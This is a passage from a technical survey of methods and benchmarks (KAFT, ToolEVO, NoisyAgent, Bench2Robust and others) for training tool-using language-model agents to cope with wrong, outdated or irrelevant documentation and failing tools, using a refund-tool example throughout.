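$$M'(c+q) = \text{the passage's answer, if } c \text{ is relevant}$$

$$M'(c+q) = M(q), \text{ if } c \text{ is irrelevant or empty}$$

To create conflicts, the researchers prompted a language model to invent plausible wrong answers. For a question about the country where officials met to dissolve the Warsaw Pact, the true answer is Hungary and the invented one is Russia, so they replaced every "Hungary" in the passage with "Russia" and made "Russia" the target answer. They call such a passage counterfactual.

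For irrelevant examples, KAFT uses random passages from elsewhere in the data and harder ones on the same subject as the question. The target is the original model's answer without a passage, even if that answer is wrong, or "unsure" if the original model indicates that it doesn't know. KAFT therefore sometimes trains the model to be cautious, but only when the passage doesn't help answer the question.

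Each training target also ends with a note on the passage, such as "from context" or "irrelevant context". In an agent, a note like this would let the surrounding software log which tool calls relied on a documentation page.

Li and colleagues measured controllability and robustness. Controllability is the share of counterfactual passages for which the model gives the passage's answer, meaning that its output contains more than 80% of the answer's words. They tested it only on questions that all the original models could answer correctly from memory, which makes it as hard as possible to get a model to follow the passage. Robustness is the share of irrelevant passages from which the model avoids extracting an answer. These passages are on the right subject, but human labellers had judged that they don't answer the question.

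The researchers compared KAFT with what they call noisy fine-tuning, in which the target is the true answer whether or not the passage supports it. For the largest model, Google's PaLM 540B, KAFT's controllability was 24 times as high as with noisy fine-tuning. Its robustness was 6 times as high, and 1.6 times that of the original model. The multiples over noisy fine-tuning are large partly because that baseline scored low. Since neither measure can exceed 100%, it must have scored no more than about 4% on controllability and 17% on robustness.

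Removing the counterfactual passages from the training data mainly lowered controllability, and removing the irrelevant ones mainly lowered robustness. Training only on relevant passages, which is how Gorilla's document-trained model learned, lowered robustness the most. The model showed little sign of memorising the invented facts. When asked the training questions again without passages, the KAFT version of PaLM 540B gave the invented answer 0.7% of the time, compared with 0.6% for the original.

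Controllability helps only when the documents are right. In one published example, the passage describes Roger Waters reuniting with his bandmates from the Rolling Stones. When asked for the band, the KAFT model answers the Rolling Stones, which counts as a success, while the other models answer Pink Floyd. A refund agent trained this way would follow the page that confuses dollars with cents as reliably as it would follow a corrected one.

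### How noisy examples teach a model to ignore documents

The most useful result for anyone assembling training data concerns what Li and colleagues call context noise. An example is noisy if its target doesn't follow from the passage, or if the passage implies one answer and the target is another. They trained models without any counterfactual passages, varied the amount of noise, and measured controllability on altered passages from TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions:

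| Training data, from most to least noisy | PaLM 62B | T5 XXL |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy fine-tuning | 15% | 37% |
| KAFT, where a passage is relevant if it contains the answer's words | 20% | 51% |
| KAFT with stricter checks of relevance | 33% | 54% |
| KAFT without the TriviaQA training data | 52% | 69% |

In the last row, the model that had never trained on TriviaQA followed TriviaQA passages best. A search engine collected those passages, and many contain the words of the answer without supporting it. When the answer can't be worked out from the passage, a model in training can reduce its error only by relying on something else, so it learns to rely less on passages.

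This casts doubt on part of RAFT's recipe. RAFT's examples without the correct document still have the correct answer as their target, so they are noise by this definition. KAFT avoids the problem by setting the target to what the model would have answered on its own. RAFT's tests contained no pages that contradicted the model's memory, so it is unknown whether RAFT makes agents slower to accept a renamed argument, and trainers who adopt the recipe should measure this.

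Tool-calling data collected from logs can also train a model to ignore documentation. This happens when, for example, the logged calls use `charge_id` but the stored page still has `payment_id`. A data set with many such mismatches would produce an agent that ignores correct pages too.

### Resisting irrelevant pages

KAFT needed a large training set, built separately for each model. Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues (2023), in *Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context*, used only about 1,000 examples for single-step questions. They fine-tuned Llama-2-13B on prompts that contained the top search result, a low-ranked result or a random passage, each equally often. Compared with training on top results alone, training on the mixture raised scores by an average of 0.2 points when the test used top results and 3.2 points when it used random passages.

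This data is also noisy by Li and colleagues' definition, because the target is always the correct answer. The researchers reduced the problem by dropping single-step questions that a stronger model couldn't answer from memory. They acknowledge that this filter doesn't guarantee that the model being trained knows the answer or that the passage contains it.

They also tried a filter that needs no fine-tuning of the main model. A small model checks whether the passage entails the answer, and if it doesn't, the system uses the answer the main model gives without any passage. The filter prevented harm from bad passages but also discarded useful ones. In a hand check of such cases, the small model had misjudged about half. The filter would not stop a false page, because a page that gives the amount in dollars fully supports the wrong call.

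*REAR* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2024) adds a component to the model that scores how relevant a document is, and the model receives this score as an extra input before it answers. In one test, REAR answered 73.84% of questions correctly when given a relevant document and 20.09% when given an irrelevant one. Self-RAG, an earlier method, answered 6.23% correctly with an irrelevant document, even though it was scored more leniently. REAR's drop from 73.84% to 20.09% doesn't measure distraction alone, since the model may be unable to answer many of the questions from memory.

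A stale refund page would get a high relevance score because it is about refunds. REAR's one check that bears on truth applies when several documents lead to different answers. It sets the relevance score to zero and measures how probable each answer is based on the model's own knowledge. Also using this probability to choose the answer raised the average over four test sets from 46.62% to 47.10%, so the model's knowledge helped little in choosing between documents in these tests.

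### What newer models do in a conflict

KAFT was originally meant to fix models that ignored passages, but many recent models tend to follow passages even when they are false. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) put one false sentence before each of 450 factual questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the false sentence 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%.

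The models followed the false sentence less often when the prompt included their own earlier answer from memory, followed by a new source that disagreed. Claude then followed the false sentence 85.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 84.0%. Resistance was stronger for well-known facts, which is encouraging because models are most likely to remember those correctly. But every inserted sentence was false, so the experiment can't show how often the same models would have rejected a true correction. Including the earlier answer may have made them reject more true corrections as well.

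Instructions also affect how often models follow false text. When the prompt asked for an answer from the model's own knowledge, the five models tested followed the false sentence between 6% and 71% of the time. *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) found that such instructions work badly when the false text is plausible. GPT-5.2, told to rely on its own knowledge, scored 89.2% with a passage that agreed with its memory, 71.8% with an implausible contradiction and 33.7% with a plausible one. Wrong tool documentation is nearly always plausible, since a refund amount in dollars, for example, doesn't look odd.

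A model's tendency to follow its context over its memory can change with the wording of the prompt. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, gave 31 open models prompts such as a statement that London is the capital of Poland, followed by a question about Poland's capital. Larger models relied on memory more, though the strength of the effect varied between model families. Changing only the wording of the question, for example by starting it with "Of course", could change a model's reliance on memory by up to 95 percentage points.

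Their comparison also includes reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. Averaged over six kinds of fact, the reasoning version of the Ministral-3 models relied on memory 5.0 points less than the base version, while the version trained to follow instructions relied on it 20.9 points more. In the Qwen3 family, further training of the base model lowered reliance on memory by 12.7 points. Knowing that a model reasons or follows instructions therefore doesn't let a trainer predict how it will treat documentation, and test results from one prompt format may not hold for another.

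Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025), in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, tested the harder skill of accepting a new premise and combining it with other remembered facts. One prompt states that heavy rain makes deserts expand and asks whether heavy rain promotes the growth of cacti. When the premise contradicted memory, GPT-4o and the reasoning model GPT-5 (Thinking) scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on 160 examples helped only slightly in these cases, but raised accuracy to about 90% when the premise was new without contradicting memory.

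The result may overstate the difficulty, since a model that rejects an absurd premise will answer no and be marked wrong. Still, agents need this skill. If a new page asks for amounts in the currency's smallest unit, the agent has to override its memory that amounts are in dollars and still remember that the yen has no smaller unit in use. KAFT's controllability test doesn't measure this skill because its passages contain the whole answer. Yamin and colleagues also found that simple fine-tuning on counterfactual premises can damage the knowledge stored in the model.

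*When LLMs Lag Behind* (Ashik, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence to the case of tool documentation. It tests 11 models on 270 real changes to Python libraries, all made after December 2023, by asking them to write code that uses each changed function. The documentation is correct, but the model's memory may be outdated. Given only a short note about the change, the models adopted at least part of it in 74.64% of answers, and 42.55% of those answers ran. With the full documentation, 66.36% ran. If the two averages for the short note can be multiplied, about 32% of all answers given that note both adopted at least part of the change and ran.

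Ashik and colleagues attribute much of this to persistent old knowledge, but their error counts only partly support this explanation. When a model failed to adopt a change, it used the old function in 16.4% of cases and left out the required function in 42.1%. More than a third of the changes (97 of 270) are new functions, so the models had no earlier version to remember. Weak coding ability probably explains many of the failures, because the models include CodeLlama and GPT-4o-mini, which are far behind current ones. Asking the models to reason first or to check their own code raised the share of code that ran by about 11 percentage points.

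### Training an agent on altered procedures

*SimCRAFT* goes further than KAFT by teaching an agent to overrule wrong details in a document about the right task. The agent, built on a 7-billion-parameter model, analyses satellite images with 36 tools. For each request, a search component adds up to two standard procedures (worked sequences of tool calls for similar requests) to the prompt.

During training, the researchers randomly replace some of these procedures with ones for unrelated tasks, or change a parameter inside a suitable one, such as the satellite from Sentinel-2 to Landsat-8. The target remains the same sequence of tool calls, which has passed automatic checks of argument types, file paths and the compatibility of sensors with tools.

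The ablation adds the two alterations separately, each with a probability of 15%. Planning success is the share of tasks for which the plan is executable and matches the reference plan, and the last column is the share of arguments that are exactly right:

| Training | Planning success | Exact arguments |
|---|---|---|
| No alterations (ordinary RAFT) | 78.6% | 73.4% |
| Unrelated procedures only | 81.7% | 75.3% |
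| Changed parameters only | 80.4% | 78.2% |
| Both | 83.2% | 79.6% |

Changed parameters mostly improve the arguments. The gains in planning success are modest, since 1.8 points is only nine of the 500 test tasks. Success fell to 81.1% when the probability of alteration was 30%, and to 76.9% at 50%, which is below the score without alterations. KAFT's finding on noise may explain this drop, because when a parameter is changed, the document implies one answer and the target is another. Too many such examples may teach the agent to stop using the procedures.

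The search component supplies unaltered procedures at test time, so the ablation shows that training on altered procedures improves planning with good ones. It doesn't measure whether the agent resists wrong ones, which would require altering the procedures in the test prompts as well.

An agent can also overrule a changed parameter more simply, without judging the procedure. The user's request, once complete, often names the satellite, the dates and the place, so the agent can copy these values from it and take only the order of the steps from the procedure. This is a good habit, but it wouldn't help with the refund tool, since no customer mentions `charge_id`.

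*SimCRAFT* trains the agent to ask questions when a user's request is incomplete, but not when a document looks wrong. In about half of its training examples, the simulated user leaves out a necessary detail and the target response is a question. An even split between complete and incomplete requests gave the best results, and planning success was below 80.3% when all requests were of one kind.

### What training cannot tell apart

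None of these studies derives the limit of what such training could achieve. That limit follows from cross-entropy, the usual fine-tuning loss, which penalises a model more when it gives the target answer less probability.

Let $x$ be everything that the model has to go on: the request, the page with all its visible features, and its own memory. Suppose that the page and memory disagree and exactly one of them is right. Let $q(x)$ be the share of training examples with these features in which the page is right. If the model gives probability $p$ to the page's answer and $1-p$ to the remembered one, its average loss is

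$$L(p) = -q(x)\log p - (1-q(x))\log(1-p)$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $p = q(x)$, so the model learns how often pages with these features are correct. As in the rename table, it can't distinguish a false page from a correct one with the same features, however long it trains. When the model picks the more probable answer, its accuracy on these pages is at most the larger of $q(x)$ and $1-q(x)$.

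Take a store of tool pages in which half are marked as old. Suppose that recent pages are right 95% of the time and old ones 30% of the time:

| Policy | Recent pages | Old pages | All pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follow the page | 95% | 30% | 62.5% |
| Follow recent pages, use memory otherwise | 95% | 70% | 82.5% |

The second policy's 20-point gain comes entirely from the date mark. Without the mark, every page looks the same and is right 62.5% of the time, so the model can do no better than follow every page. It cannot use the second policy, even if the training set has a perfect target for each example.

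The better policy still discards a correct page in 15% of all cases and follows a false one in 2.5%. If the agent instead asked someone about every old page, and that person answered correctly, only the 2.5% would remain, but the agent would be asking in half of its conflicts. Without dates, it would have no basis for choosing which pages to ask about.

This also explains the effect of the choice of target in the earlier methods. KAFT always uses the passage's answer as the target when the passage is relevant, which fixes $q(x)$ at 1 and makes following the passage the right policy in training. *SimCRAFT* lowers $q(x)$ for the parameters in its procedures. Altering many pages so that the model sees enough false ones also teaches it that pages are often false. If pages are more reliable in use than in training, the agent will reject too many of them.

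The limit applies only to what the model can't observe, so training data should include any version numbers, changelogs and server replies that will be available to the agent in deployment.

### Whether memory is a sound fallback

When the page for a software interface is wrong, the model's memory may be wrong too, a possibility the worked case leaves out. *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (2026) points out that training data mixes code for old and current versions of a library, so a model may keep recommending deprecated functions, which the library's developers plan to remove. Newer training data won't necessarily solve this. *Don't Use a Cannon to Kill a Fly* (2025) cites a finding that developers eventually replace only 22% of the deprecated uses in their code.

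In a study led by Wang, which Ashik and colleagues cite, 25% to 38% of the library calls examined used deprecated functions. Models also struggle to write code for a stated library version. Ashik and colleagues report success rates of 48% to 51% for the best models on GitChameleon 2.0, a benchmark of such tasks. *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (2026) cites a test in which GPT-4o solved only 39.9% of 116 Python problems within ten attempts. It also cites work by Kuhar and others in which accuracy was lower for recently released versions.

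These figures come mostly from superseded models, and current models probably do better on versions that were in their training data. But even a very capable model won't have learned about changes made after its training ended.

How good does memory have to be? Let $s$ be the probability that memory is right when an old page is wrong. In the worked case, following recent pages and using memory otherwise gives an accuracy of

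$$0.5 \times 0.95 + 0.5 \times 0.70 \times s = 0.475 + 0.35s$$

This beats the 62.5% from always following the page only if $s$ is above about 43%. The published success rates cover whole programs and don't separate out cases with a wrong page, so they aren't estimates of $s$. But they are close enough to 43% that a trainer should measure how well the agent remembers the tools in question before teaching it to rely on memory.

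*Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026), a keynote paper, reports that models were less likely to accept what a passage said about facts that change or that people dispute. A fact's changeability predicted this resistance better than its popularity did. Jeripity Venkata found no such effect using the number of edits to a fact's database entry, but his questions concerned stable facts, such as who directed a film. If the keynote's result holds for tool interfaces, models will rely on memory most where it is most likely to be out of date.

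Trainers can try to correct the model's outdated knowledge directly. The 2026 work on unlearning describes an editing method that changes a model's weights so that it prefers the current function to the deprecated one. This removes the conflict, whereas a correction in the prompt leaves the old knowledge in place. But someone has to know about each change before editing the model, and that person can usually correct the documentation page with much less work.

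The original model may have no memory of a private tool. If the shop's refund tool has never appeared in public code, any call the model writes from memory is a guess based on other payment services. In the worked case, $s$ is then close to zero, and falling back on memory gives 47.5%, compared with 62.5% from following every page. Fine-tuning on the shop's own calls would teach the model the tool, but only as it was when the shop collected the data. After the next change, the agent needs evidence from the tool itself, which is why later methods such as ToolEVO let the agent call changed tools during training.

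## Training agents to recover when the documentation is out of date

A server whose interface has changed usually rejects calls written for the old one, and the error message can contain information that the outdated documentation lacks. Static fine-tuning data has no such errors, because every documented call in it works. *Learning Evolving Tools for Large Language Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced ToolEVO, which adds these errors to training. It keeps the old interface in the prompt while the server runs a changed one, lets the model try calls, and fine-tunes the model on the attempts that end in a right answer.

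### How ToolEVO gathers its training data

ToolEVO collects attempts with Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from the Go program AlphaGo. The root of the tree is the task together with the old documentation. Each branch is one step by the model, which consists of a short written thought, a tool call and the server's reply. The search repeats four operations:

1. *Selection.* The program follows the most promising branches from the root until it reaches a step that it hasn't explored further.
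2. *Expansion.* The model proposes five possible next steps, and the server runs the call in each.
3. *Simulation.* The program picks one of the five at random and lets the model continue until the task ends. A right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns −1.
4. *Backpropagation.* The program updates the average reward of every step on that path.

Selection uses a formula called PUCT:

$$\text{PUCT}(s,a) = Q(s,a) + c_{puct} \cdot P(s,a) \cdot \frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1 + N(s,a)}$$

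Here $s$ is everything in the prompt so far, and $a$ is a possible next step. $Q(s,a)$ is the average reward of the attempts that took step $a$ from $s$, and $P(s,a)$ is the probability the model assigns to that step. $N(s)$ is the number of times the search has visited $s$, and $N(s,a)$ is the number of times it took step $a$ from there. The constant $c_{puct}$, which the researchers set to 1.25, controls how much the search explores. The second term for a step shrinks each time the search takes that step, so the search tries a likely step first but favors it less if it keeps failing.

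In the refund example, the shop has renamed `payment_id` to `charge_id` and the prompt still contains last year's page. One episode could go as follows:

1. The model calls `create_refund` with `payment_id` and 25, following the page.
2. The server rejects the call. The error message reports that this form is deprecated and recommends `create_refund(charge_id, amount)`.
3. The model proposes five reactions to the error. Most of them repeat the old call with small variations, and one uses `charge_id`.
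4. The search tries the call with `charge_id`, and the server accepts it.
5. The model calls `UpdateTool`, a special tool that adds a new description to the prompt. The model writes this description itself, from the error message and the successful call.
6. The model reports the refund, and the attempt earns a reward of 1.

The formula matters in step 3. Suppose the model gives the old call a probability of 0.6 and the new one 0.1, and the search has tried the old call once from this point and failed. The old call then scores $-1 + 1.25 \times 0.6 \times 1/2 = -0.625$. If an untried step starts with $Q = 0$, the new call scores $1.25 \times 0.1 \times 1/1 = 0.125$. The search therefore takes the new call next, although the model gives it a much lower probability.

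Earlier methods often stopped or went back a step when a call failed. ToolEVO continues from the error, so its successful attempts contain the failed call, the model's reflection on it and the correction. The model being trained writes all of this without help from a stronger one. Chen, Zhang and colleagues built 20 trees for each question and kept up to four successful attempts, which gave them 27,823 attempts by Llama3-8B and 32,034 by Qwen2-7B. They then fine-tuned each model on its own attempts, with the loss

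$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid \mathcal{D}, \mathcal{P}_c)$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model, $y^+$ a successful attempt, $\mathcal{D}$ the task and $\mathcal{P}_c$ the old documentation.

KAFT's experiments showed that a model learns to ignore documents when its training targets contradict them for no visible reason. In ToolEVO's data, the target contradicts the documentation after an error message, so the model can learn to associate such errors with departing from the documentation.

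The tree search only produces training data. In the tests, the model works through each task once, without the search. During training, the search makes many wrong calls by design. These did no harm here because the tools only look up data and run small programs, but a shop training an agent this way would need a copy of its refund tool that moves no money.

### ToolQA-D and its scores

ToolQA-D, the benchmark built to test ToolEVO, adapts an existing set of questions that a model can answer only by using tools. Its 700 easy and 730 hard questions cover seven datasets, including flights, coffee prices, Airbnb listings and a personal agenda. GPT-4 created two new versions of 11 of the 12 tools by changing their names, arguments and response formats. The first version is used for training and the second only for testing. For example, `LoadDB` became `InitializeDatabase` in the first version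 and `Init_DB` in the second. The score depends only on the final answer, so the same answer key works for every version.

For comparison, the researchers trained each model by static fine-tuning, using data gathered with the same tree search on a server that matched the documentation. The comparison therefore measures the effect of the changed server. It doesn't show whether the tree search was necessary, since simpler trial and error on the changed server might have worked as well.

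The scores are percentages of right answers, averaged over the seven collections. The prompt contained the old documentation in every case:

| | Easy, server unchanged | Easy, changed as in training | Easy, changed in a new way | Hard, server unchanged | Hard, changed as in training | Hard, changed in a new way |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama3-8B** | | | | | | |
| Untuned | 35.5 | 31.5 | 10.7 | 14.9 | 9.8 | 8.0 |
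| Static fine-tuning | 70.2 | 37.2 | 20.4 | 29.5 | 13.0 | 9.0 |
| ToolEVO | 66.7 | 66.2 | 61.6 | 30.3 | 28.9 | 28.3 |
| **Qwen2-7B** | | | | | | |
| Untuned | 48.2 | 41.5 | 42.4 | 14.8 | 13.5 | 11.1 |
| Static fine-tuning | 68.8 | 40.8 | 47.8 | 30.8 | 17.3 | 16.9 |
| ToolEVO | 70.7 | 68.7 | 65.3 | 31.5 | 32.1 | 27.7 |

Statically fine-tuned models lose the most points when the server changes. On easy questions, the statically fine-tuned Llama3-8B drops 49.8 points between the first and third columns, while the untuned model drops 24.8. But the fine-tuned model started much higher, and it still beats the untuned one by almost ten points on the new interface. Both lose about 70% of their starting scores.

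Static fine-tuning beats the untuned model in seven of the eight comparisons (two models, two levels of difficulty and two changed servers). The exception is Qwen2-7B on easy questions with the server changed as in training, where the fine-tuned model scores 40.8 against 41.5, a gap of only about five questions. Llama3-8B's lead on hard questions with the new interface is hardly larger (9.0 against 8.0). When the tools change on this benchmark, static fine-tuning therefore loses much or most of its gain, but it seldom leaves the model worse than it was before training.

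The researchers also sorted 50 of each model's failures on the new interface by cause. The static model kept calling the deprecated tool in 78% of its failures, although the error messages contained the replacement. Gorilla's document-trained model behaved similarly, copying the call from whatever page it received. The ToolEVO model kept calling the deprecated tool in 2% of its failures. In 68%, it called the new tools successfully but planned badly, for example by repeating calls without noticing that it already had the answer.

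ToolEVO also did well with correct documentation, even though the documentation of all 11 tools was wrong throughout its training. On easy questions, Llama3-8B scored 3.5 points lower than with static fine-tuning, and Qwen2-7B scored 1.9 points higher. A likely reason the models did not falsely reject correct documentation is that the training attempts often begin with the documented call and try something else only after an error. Removing the failed calls from the training data might undo this benefit, because the model would then learn to skip the documented call.

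Larger models needed less help. Without any fine-tuning, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 65.2, 63.5 and 60.2 on the easy questions, close to the scores of Llama3-8B with ToolEVO. So a capable model can often follow a clear error message without special training, although Claude's score on the hard questions fell from 45.3 to 32.1 on the new interface. Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, and current models are probably better at this. If so, ToolEVO would matter most to people who run small models.

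### What the recovery depends on

In an ablation, the researchers removed parts of the method and tested Llama3-8B on the new interface:

| | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Full ToolEVO | 61.6 | 28.3 |
| Without tool updates | 55.4 | 21.9 |
| Without self-reflection | 41.7 | 15.5 |

Without tool updates, the model has to find the new form again in the record of earlier calls each time it needs the tool. The loss is moderate, perhaps because the record stays in the prompt. The version in the last row removes reflection only on ordinary mistakes in calls. The model still reflects on messages about deprecated tools, since it could hardly cope with a changed server otherwise. Correcting ordinary mistakes therefore accounts for about 20 points on the easy questions.

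All these scores also depend on how the researchers made the changes. They instructed GPT-4 to keep the meaning of each name, so `RetrieveAgenda` became `Fetch_Agenda_Data` for training and `Call_Retrieve_On_Agenda` for testing. The two versions also share most of their other changes. Both add an argument for the number of results to the agenda search, split one filter condition into several, and require a set phrase before program code. The test changes therefore differ from the training changes mainly in their names. Real updates can also remove a function, divide one tool into two, or switch from dollars to cents.

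In separate tests with the Llama3 models, renamed arguments hurt performance more than renamed tools did, and changed response formats hurt it little. The researchers' explanation is that a model easily overlooks a small change to the arguments when the tool's name stays the same. The refund tool's renamed field is an example of such a change.

The server's error messages help the agent even more. When the agent correctly calls an outdated tool, the reply contains the new tool's name, its argument and an example value. The test then measures whether the model follows this reply over the documentation in its prompt, which is a useful skill but much easier than working out the new interface. The prompt for every method also includes an instruction on what to do after discovering a deprecated tool, although the researchers write that they deliberately avoided any hint that tools might become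 deprecated.

Many servers won't be this helpful, and clients need not pass on the error for a tool that no longer exists. Even when an error does arrive, its wording makes a large difference:

| Error after the agent sends `payment_id` | What the agent still has to work out |
|---|---|
| "Deprecated, use `charge_id`" | Nothing |
| "Unknown field `payment_id`" | The new name |
| "Bad request" | Which part of the call is wrong, and then the new name |
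| No error | That anything is wrong at all |

ToolQA-D covers the first row well. It also includes vague errors, returned when the agent makes an ordinary mistake in a call. The published example reads "assume all the actions are permitted in this environment and try again", which doesn't identify the faulty argument. The ablation shows that the model can learn to recover from such errors. But the server has often recommended the new interface by then, so the model can compare its call with the recommended one. An agent that gets "Bad request" for its first refund call has only the outdated page to compare with. It could guess, or look for a newer page or an example of a successful call.

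In the last row, the agent gets no error to reflect on. Given the page with the wrong unit, a model trained with ToolEVO sends 25, the server accepts it, and the model's training on error messages gives it no reason to check the payment. The method could in principle cover this case, because the reward depends on how the task ends and not on whether a call succeeds. If the training server had such a unit change and a second tool for looking up the payment, the search would reward attempts that look it up and pay the missing $24.75. ToolQA-D has no changes of this kind, so it is unknown how well a model would learn from them.

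### Training with tools that fail at random

Documentation is only one reason why calls fail. Servers also time out or return damaged data, and several studies from 2025 and 2026 train agents to cope with that. Most of them use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts each task several times, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the better ones more probable. In a widely used form, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an attempt with reward $r_i$ has the advantage

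$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and the standard deviation of the rewards in its group. Training reinforces attempts with a positive advantage and discourages the others.

*Learning to Act under Noise* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called NoisyAgent that uses this kind of training. The tool documentation stays correct, but a second language model alters the tools' results by replacing them with errors, cutting them short, padding them or inserting false information. It also makes the simulated users vague, inconsistent or long-winded. At most half of the attempts at each task are noisy. Training starts without noise, and the program adds more noise whenever the success rate in noisy attempts comes within five percentage points of the rate in clean ones.

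The researchers calculate advantages separately for clean and noisy attempts. For example, if a task has equal numbers of each, and 80% of the clean attempts and 40% of the noisy ones succeed, then in a single group every success would have an advantage of 0.82. In separate groups, a clean success has an advantage of 0.5 and a noisy success has 1.22, so training puts more weight on the attempts in which the model overcame a problem.

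NoisyAgent tested two Qwen3 models on six kinds of customer task. Its method scored 1.3 to 7 points higher than the same reinforcement learning without noise in the noisy tests, and 0.5 to 3 points higher in the clean ones. The gains depended on the amount of noise in training. On delivery tasks with noise, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 16.00% after training without noise and 21.50% with the full method, but only 13.25% when every training attempt was noisy. Training with too many altered procedures also harmed SimCRAFT's agent.

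These averages combine noisy users with noisy tools, so they don't show how much the model learned about tools. Separate results for noisy tools would be useful because false information in a tool's result is the closest thing in NoisyAgent to a silent failure.

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) also tested how much noise training can tolerate, by making random tool calls return an error that the tool was unavailable while the documentation remained correct. A 3-billion-parameter model tolerated low error rates, but at 10% it learned more slowly and less steadily, and its test scores dropped clearly. At that rate, a task with 20 calls has an 88% chance of at least one failure.

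PALADIN, by Vuddanti and colleagues (2025), relies on examples instead of exploration. According to Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) in *BENCH2ROBUST*, the model trains on tasks with injected tool failures and written-out recoveries, and can retrieve similar examples when it later runs into trouble. The failures they list are timeouts, server errors and factually wrong results, which are faults in the tool's behaviour rather than in its documentation.

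### Training on misleading tool descriptions

*AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026; earlier titled *When Simulation Lies*) alters what the model reads about its tools. It uses an idea from robotics called domain randomisation. A robot that trains in a simulator with varied lighting, weights and friction is less likely to fail in the real world, because real conditions are more likely to resemble conditions it trained in.

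The training method ToolRL-DR applies 16 kinds of alteration to about 4,000 tool-use examples and trains a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on them by reinforcement learning. Some alterations are harmless, such as typos in the request or a reworded description. Six add a second tool to the prompt, usually with the same name as the right one and sometimes with wrong arguments. Another six change the information the model uses to choose between similar tools, for example by giving the right tool a misleading description and adding an appealing suffix such as `_Fast` or `_Budget` to a competing tool's name. In these cases the documentation itself is partly wrong.

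A further six alterations appear only in the tests. There, the model's first call returns an error whatever it contains, and the model has one more turn. These percentages of correct calls follow from the accuracies and losses that the researchers report:

| Training of Qwen2.5-3B | No alteration | Extra tool, usually with the same name | Misleading names and descriptions | First call fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
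| None | 60.8 | 41.3 | 16.2 | 37.1 |
| Static supervised fine-tuning | 59.8 | 41.4 | 15.5 | 2.1 |
| Reinforcement learning, clean examples | 63.8 | 49.5 | 18.8 | 32.3 |
| Reinforcement learning, altered examples | 64.3 | 49.6 | 31.2 | 41.2 |

After static supervised fine-tuning, the model recovers from only 2.1% of failed calls, whereas the untuned model recovers from more than a third. On ToolQA-D, static fine-tuning usually left a model at least slightly ahead of the untuned one. This may be because the ToolQA-D training data consists of complete attempts with server replies, in which the model will have made and corrected some ordinary mistakes, while a model trained only to write one good call never has to respond to a bad result during training.

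Training on altered examples helped most with misleading names and descriptions, where accuracy was 12.4 points higher than after training on clean examples. Much of this gain came from practice on the same kinds of alteration, and training on one kind of wrong documentation carried over only weakly to another. In a separate experiment, Zhou and colleagues left misleading descriptions out of the training data, and accuracy on them rose only from 18.8% to 23.0%. It reached 30.3% when a training set of the same size included them.

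It did not help in the cases with an extra tool, where the two kinds of reinforcement learning perform equally well. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the model is too small to tell the two entries apart. These cases are also the most similar to a search that returns last year's refund page beside the current one. Models might do better in them if each entry had a date or version number.

The researchers were surprised that the model trained on altered examples recovered better after a failed first call, since its training data contained no such failures. They attribute the improvement to greater persistence. In 1,194 tests, the model trained on clean examples failed 808 times, and in 380 of those it gave up without another call. The model trained on altered examples failed 702 times and gave up in about 240, but it made about 460 wrong calls, compared with 428 for the other model. Giving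 up less often is an improvement when the tool looks something up, but with a refund tool, the extra wrong calls could cost more than the successful retries are worth.

### Bench2Robust: retrying, switching and stopping

Unlike NoisyAgent and ToolRL-DR, Bench2Robust controls which response to a failure is the right one. The framework, built by Chen, Nguyen and colleagues at Amazon, assigns each training task to one of three situations. In the first, the original tool still works and the agent should retry. In the second, that tool is blocked for the whole task and the agent has to switch to another with the same function. In the third, every route is blocked, so the agent should stop and pass the problem on.

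Calls to unblocked tools also fail at random 40% of the time, up to a limit of five failures per task. Six of the nine failure types return an error message, such as a timeout, and the other three silently return missing, outdated or slightly wrong values. The tool documentation is correct throughout. One error message suggests that it is wrong by reporting an unknown or missing field, which the researchers call schema drift, but the program sends this message at random and the documented call remains valid.

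The agent gets help from two sources. One is reinforcement learning on 937 retail tasks. The other is Bayesian Tool Memory (BTM), a block of text in the prompt with rules for recovery, a list of alternative tools, and estimates of how often tasks still succeeded after each type of error. BTM needs no retraining, like the run-time repairs in the next section. Success rates for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 402 new retail tasks were as follows:

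| | No failures | Failures, standard tools | Failures, extra alternative tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 64.3 | 20.1 | 31.9 |
| With BTM | 65.3 | 36.9 | 43.6 |
| With reinforcement learning | 64.5 | 26.4 | 38.8 |
| With both | 63.9 | 40.8 | 45.5 |

The text in the prompt helps more than the training does. However, the program updates the estimates after each test task using the benchmark's judgment of whether the task succeeded, which a deployed agent would not have. Without these updates, BTM still raised the score from 23.2% to 37.8% on a larger set of tasks that included the training tasks, so most of its benefit doesn't depend on the updates. On the same set, ordinary supervised fine-tuning and ordinary GRPO scored within one percentage point of the base model.

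The failure rate is deliberately severe, and the gain shrinks as tools become more reliable. When 95% of calls ran without failing, the base model succeeded in 53.2% of the tasks and the full system in 62.2%. Training on retail tasks also helped only slightly in other fields. Without BTM, the trained model gained 2.7 points on airline tasks and 1.5 on a general test of tool calls. Each trained model comes from a single training run, so differences this small may be due to chance.

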